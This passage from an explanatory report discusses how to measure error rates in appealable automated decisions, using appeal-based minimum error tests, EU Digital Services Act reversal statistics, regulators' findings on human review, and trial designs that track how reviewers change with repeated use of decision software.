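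Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, base a test on this distinction. They work at Meta and write about removed posts, but the same reasoning applies to any decision that people can appeal. An estimate of the error rate is reliable only if the people who appeal resemble those who don't. A minimum for the error rate doesn't depend on that assumption, because fewer appeals only put it further below the true rate.

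The test compares the minimum with a target that the organisation set beforehand:

(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

D is the number of decisions and R is the number later reversed. ε (epsilon) is the largest share of those reversals that might not have been real errors, and b is the highest error rate the organisation said it would accept. If the left side is larger, the organisation missed its target.

In the researchers' example, a platform removes a million posts, with a target of at most 3% wrong, and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. To show that it met the target, the platform would have to show that more than 36.2% of those reversals were mistaken. It could know that it had missed the target before every appeal was decided, because the number of valid reversals can only rise. It misses the target once that number passes 30,000, about 64% of the eventual total of reversals.

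The result depends on several assumptions, and the rent agency could break any of them:

| Assumption | How the agency could break it |
|---|---|
| Every reversal belongs to a decision in the count | It counts reversals made in July, including those of refusals from May |
| Each decision counts only once | A claimant appeals by phone and online, and both records show a reversal |
| The appeal reviewer used the same evidence, rules and standard | The claimant sends a document that the agency had never seen |
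| A reversal means that the first decision was wrong | A manager grants a claim to end a long complaint |
| The target applies to these decisions and came before the results | The agency chooses a target of 2% after seeing that it reversed 1.7% |

The researchers use ε to allow for some breaches of the third and fourth assumptions. The third is the hardest for a benefits agency to meet. If the woman's June payslip was in her original file, her successful appeal counts as evidence of an error. If she first sent it with her appeal, the method treats the result as a new decision and leaves it out, even though she was always entitled to the money. An agency whose claimants often win with new documents would therefore prove far fewer errors than it made.

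Suppose all the reversals in the running example rested on the original evidence. The agency reversed 170 of its 10,000 refusals, 10 of them mistakenly, so at least 160 refusals (1.6%) were wrong. If it had promised that 99% of its refusals would be right, its own records would be enough to prove that it broke the promise. The test would not detect a broken promise of 97%, even though only 95% of the refusals were right.

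### Why finding nothing proves nothing

Agarwal and colleagues stress that passing this test does not show that an organisation's decisions are good. Few people may have appealed, or the reviewers may have upheld nearly every decision. An organisation could even pass by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any more errors. Reviewers may also make the same mistake as the software. If the appeal reviewers also treated the latest month's pay as regular pay, they would wrongly uphold the decision to refuse the woman, and the organisation's records would look better.

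The researchers therefore want a third result, "uninformative", for cases where the test had no realistic chance of finding a problem. Their one clear example is when so few decisions are open to appeal that even reversing all of them would not exceed the target. For other cases, they let the organisation choose the cut-off, as long as it does so in advance. This seems too lenient. At the agency with 200 appeals, everyone could appeal, but even 200 reversals would be only 2% of refusals, so the agency could not have exceeded a 3% target. A sensible cut-off would take account of how many people actually appeal.

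The method also gives less protection to groups that rarely appeal, because they contribute few reversals. The researchers warn against using it as evidence that a system doesn't discriminate.

Comparing reversals with a maximum calculated from an audit, instead of with a target, can't reveal a decline in the decisions. The rent agency could recheck 500 random refusals, find 25 wrong, and calculate that the true error rate is probably no higher than about 7.3%, or 730 refusals. It could then set an alarm to go off if reversals exceeded that maximum. Agarwal and colleagues say they built this check first, and they prove that it doesn't work. If the software got worse and made 1,000 errors, a good audit would find about 50 in its sample, and the maximum would rise to about 1,300. Reversals would probably rise too, but they can't exceed the number of real errors, so they would stay below any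 correct maximum. The alarm can still reveal a faulty audit or mismatched records.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the test to any platform's data. The researchers point out that the test would be useless in practice if reversals always fell far below the target. That seems quite likely at most benefits agencies, so the test can supplement random rechecks and seeded cases but can't replace them.

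### Fifty million reversed decisions

Platforms have reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, or 30% of the 165 million that users contested through internal complaints, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most decisions go uncontested, so this percentage can't be used as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

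The share of challenges that succeed is easy to confuse with the share of all decisions that are reversed. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* described an earlier 35% success rate for challenges as platforms having reversed more than a third of their moderation decisions.

The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that in the second half of 2025 the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The reversal rate was 93.5% at the fashion retailer SHEIN, 67.1% at Amazon, 46.2% at TikTok, 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

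An overturn rate alone doesn't show why a platform reverses many or few of its decisions. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, that its reviewers miss more of them, or that it receives more hopeless complaints. It also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of the total for all the platforms in the data. SHEIN's high rate might reflect careless removals, or sellers who win by sending new paperwork.

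The overturn rate also depends on what counts as an appeal. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, lets people appeal when it turns down their reports. Its *Appeals by Reporters* lists 1 appeal as approved, 8 as rejected and 144 as invalid because they didn't challenge an earlier decision. The overturn rate is 11% without the invalid appeals and less than 1% with them.

Dividing the reversals by all moderation decisions would give a rough minimum error rate, but the number of decisions is uncertain. Platforms send a record of each decision to an EU database and publish totals in their own reports, so the two should match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them for eight platforms in the same half-year and found some very large gaps. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against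 users' content, but the database contained only 170,000. The table combines the paper's counts with the blog post's complaint figures.

| Platform | Share of complaints reversed | Reversals as a share of decisions in its own report | Reversals as a share of decisions in the EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 46.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| YouTube | 9.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

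Snapchat's result differs about eightfold depending on the source. TikTok's figures also appear to contradict each other. It reported that 97.6% of its automated removals were right, which leaves 2.4% wrong, yet it reversed at least 2.8% of its decisions. Both figures could be correct, because the complaints also cover decisions that people made, and some of the reversals may concern decisions from before July. Agarwal and colleagues would check for such mismatches first.

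Some of the platforms' other accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, although its systems found only 52% of the content that broke its rules. Both figures can be correct after rounding if nearly all posts are harmless, because a system is right each time it leaves a harmless post alone. The same effect explains why the caseworker who approves every refusal is right 95% of the time. YouTube reported finding 0.15% of the violating content that users posted, but 99.96% of violating adverts. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data why these discrepancies arise, and advise caution in comparing platforms.

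Results from outside bodies also need careful interpretation. According to the blog post, 85.5% of out-of-court disputes went against the platform, compared with 52% in the Commission's figures for the first half of 2025. Part of the difference is probably due to default decisions, like those of Appeals Centre Europe, which are made without anyone looking at the disputed post.

Outsiders could not apply Agarwal and colleagues' test even with perfect data, because the Act doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance. It also doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, and its reported accuracy would then be correct by definition, however many decisions were reversed. The researchers propose that platforms publish a target for each kind of decision. Because a platform might choose an easy target, they also suggest requiring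 it to publish the one it uses internally, though outsiders would struggle to check that it had.

Platforms also control how their own performance is measured. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its services. If the measuring system misses the same violating posts as the moderating system, the reported figure will be too low.

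### What organisations say about their checks

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a UK government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that people check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Only 2% said they had no oversight.

When the ICO looked more closely at recruitment, it found that managers had rejected some candidates with a click because of a low score. Keystone Law (2026) quotes the ICO's conclusion that "many employers" were probably relying on solely automated decisions. We can't tell from this how many of the 84% in the survey were exaggerating, because the survey covered different organisations from the recruitment study and included uses of AI that don't involve decisions about people, such as drafting an email.

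They may not have been exaggerating, because a survey answer depends on what the respondent counts as a check. Both Team A and Team B could truthfully say that a person handles every refusal. The same problem affects official estimates of how common automated decisions are. In the UK, 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data reported making them in 2024, but the ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead. A more useful survey would ask organisations how many wrong outputs their staff corrected last month and how they estimate the number staff missed.

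### Running a trial when reviewers change

The rent agency may want to know whether a new screen raises the catch rate. A trial can answer that, but a caseworker who has used the screen for six months may behave differently from a first-time user. He may have learned where the software goes wrong, come to trust it too much, or stopped reading its warnings. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that helps people make decisions and found that only 51 dealt with such changes (*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, 2026).

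They recommend comparing four groups at the same time. The catch rates here are invented:

| Caseworkers in month six | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Have never had the new screen | 50% |
| Have it for the first time | 65% |
| Have had it for all six months | 45% |
| Had it for five months and then lost it | 40% |

The researchers define four effects, which the agency can calculate by subtraction:

- The **immediate effect** is 65 − 50, a gain of 15 points.
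- The **habituation effect**, which comes from repeated use, is 45 − 65, a loss of 20 points.
- The **global effect**, which combines the first two, is 45 − 50, a loss of 5 points.
- The **skilling effect**, which remains after the screen is gone, is 40 − 50, a loss of 10 points.

In this example, a one-month trial would support adopting a screen that makes caseworkers worse within half a year. The last result also means that the caseworkers would do worse than before if the system broke down. If the screen instead did harm at first and helped later, the agency could let caseworkers practise on old files before using it on real claims.

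Wang and Baiocchi call their design a *stepped double wedge*. The agency randomly assigns some caseworkers to use the new screen throughout and others to use the old one throughout. The rest switch at staggered times, some from the old screen to the new one and some from the new one to the old. With switches scheduled each month over six months, the design would require 12 groups. In an agency with 17 caseworkers, most groups would have only one or two people, so the agency could use two three-month periods and four groups instead. Even then, three seeded cases per person each month would be too few, and the agency would probably have to seed more or pool results with other agencies.

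Many trials instead choose at random for each case whether the reviewer sees the software's advice. This produces more data from the same staff, but each reviewer's experience with the advice carries over to the next case. Caseworkers who see the advice on half their files get less used to it than those who see it on every file, so the trial can understate how much trust and fatigue grow. Researchers who analysed a trial of one judge's pretrial decisions looked for carry-over between cases and found none, but said their test might have been too weak to detect it.

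The stepped design estimates the overall effect less precisely than splitting caseworkers into two permanent groups, which would be better for an agency that needs only that figure. It also relies on the software staying the same throughout and on caseworkers not influencing each other. In a shared office, someone with the new screen may well tell a colleague about the back-pay problem. Assigning whole offices instead of individual caseworkers would reduce this influence, but few agencies have enough offices.

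### A compact set of measures

The rent agency could report the following figures every quarter. If it can't report them all, it should keep the catch rate and the false-override rate, because the other figures are little help in judging reviewers without those two.

| Measure | How to get it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Count the overrides | Whether any of them were right |
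| Catch rate | Plant seeded cases, or recheck random files | Faults that nobody thought to plant, or that the checkers also miss |
| False-override rate | Recheck the overrides | How many people it affects, since 2% of 9,500 is 190 |
| d' | Calculate it from the two rates above | Which kind of mistake does more harm |
| Errors left after review | Recheck random final decisions | Rare faults, and faults concentrated in a small group |
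| Overturn rate | Divide reversals by decided appeals | Everyone who didn't appeal |
| Proven error rate | Divide valid reversals by all decisions | Most errors, if few people appeal or reviewers rarely reverse |
| Change in catch rate with use | Compare new and experienced users in a trial | Later changes to the software or the staff |
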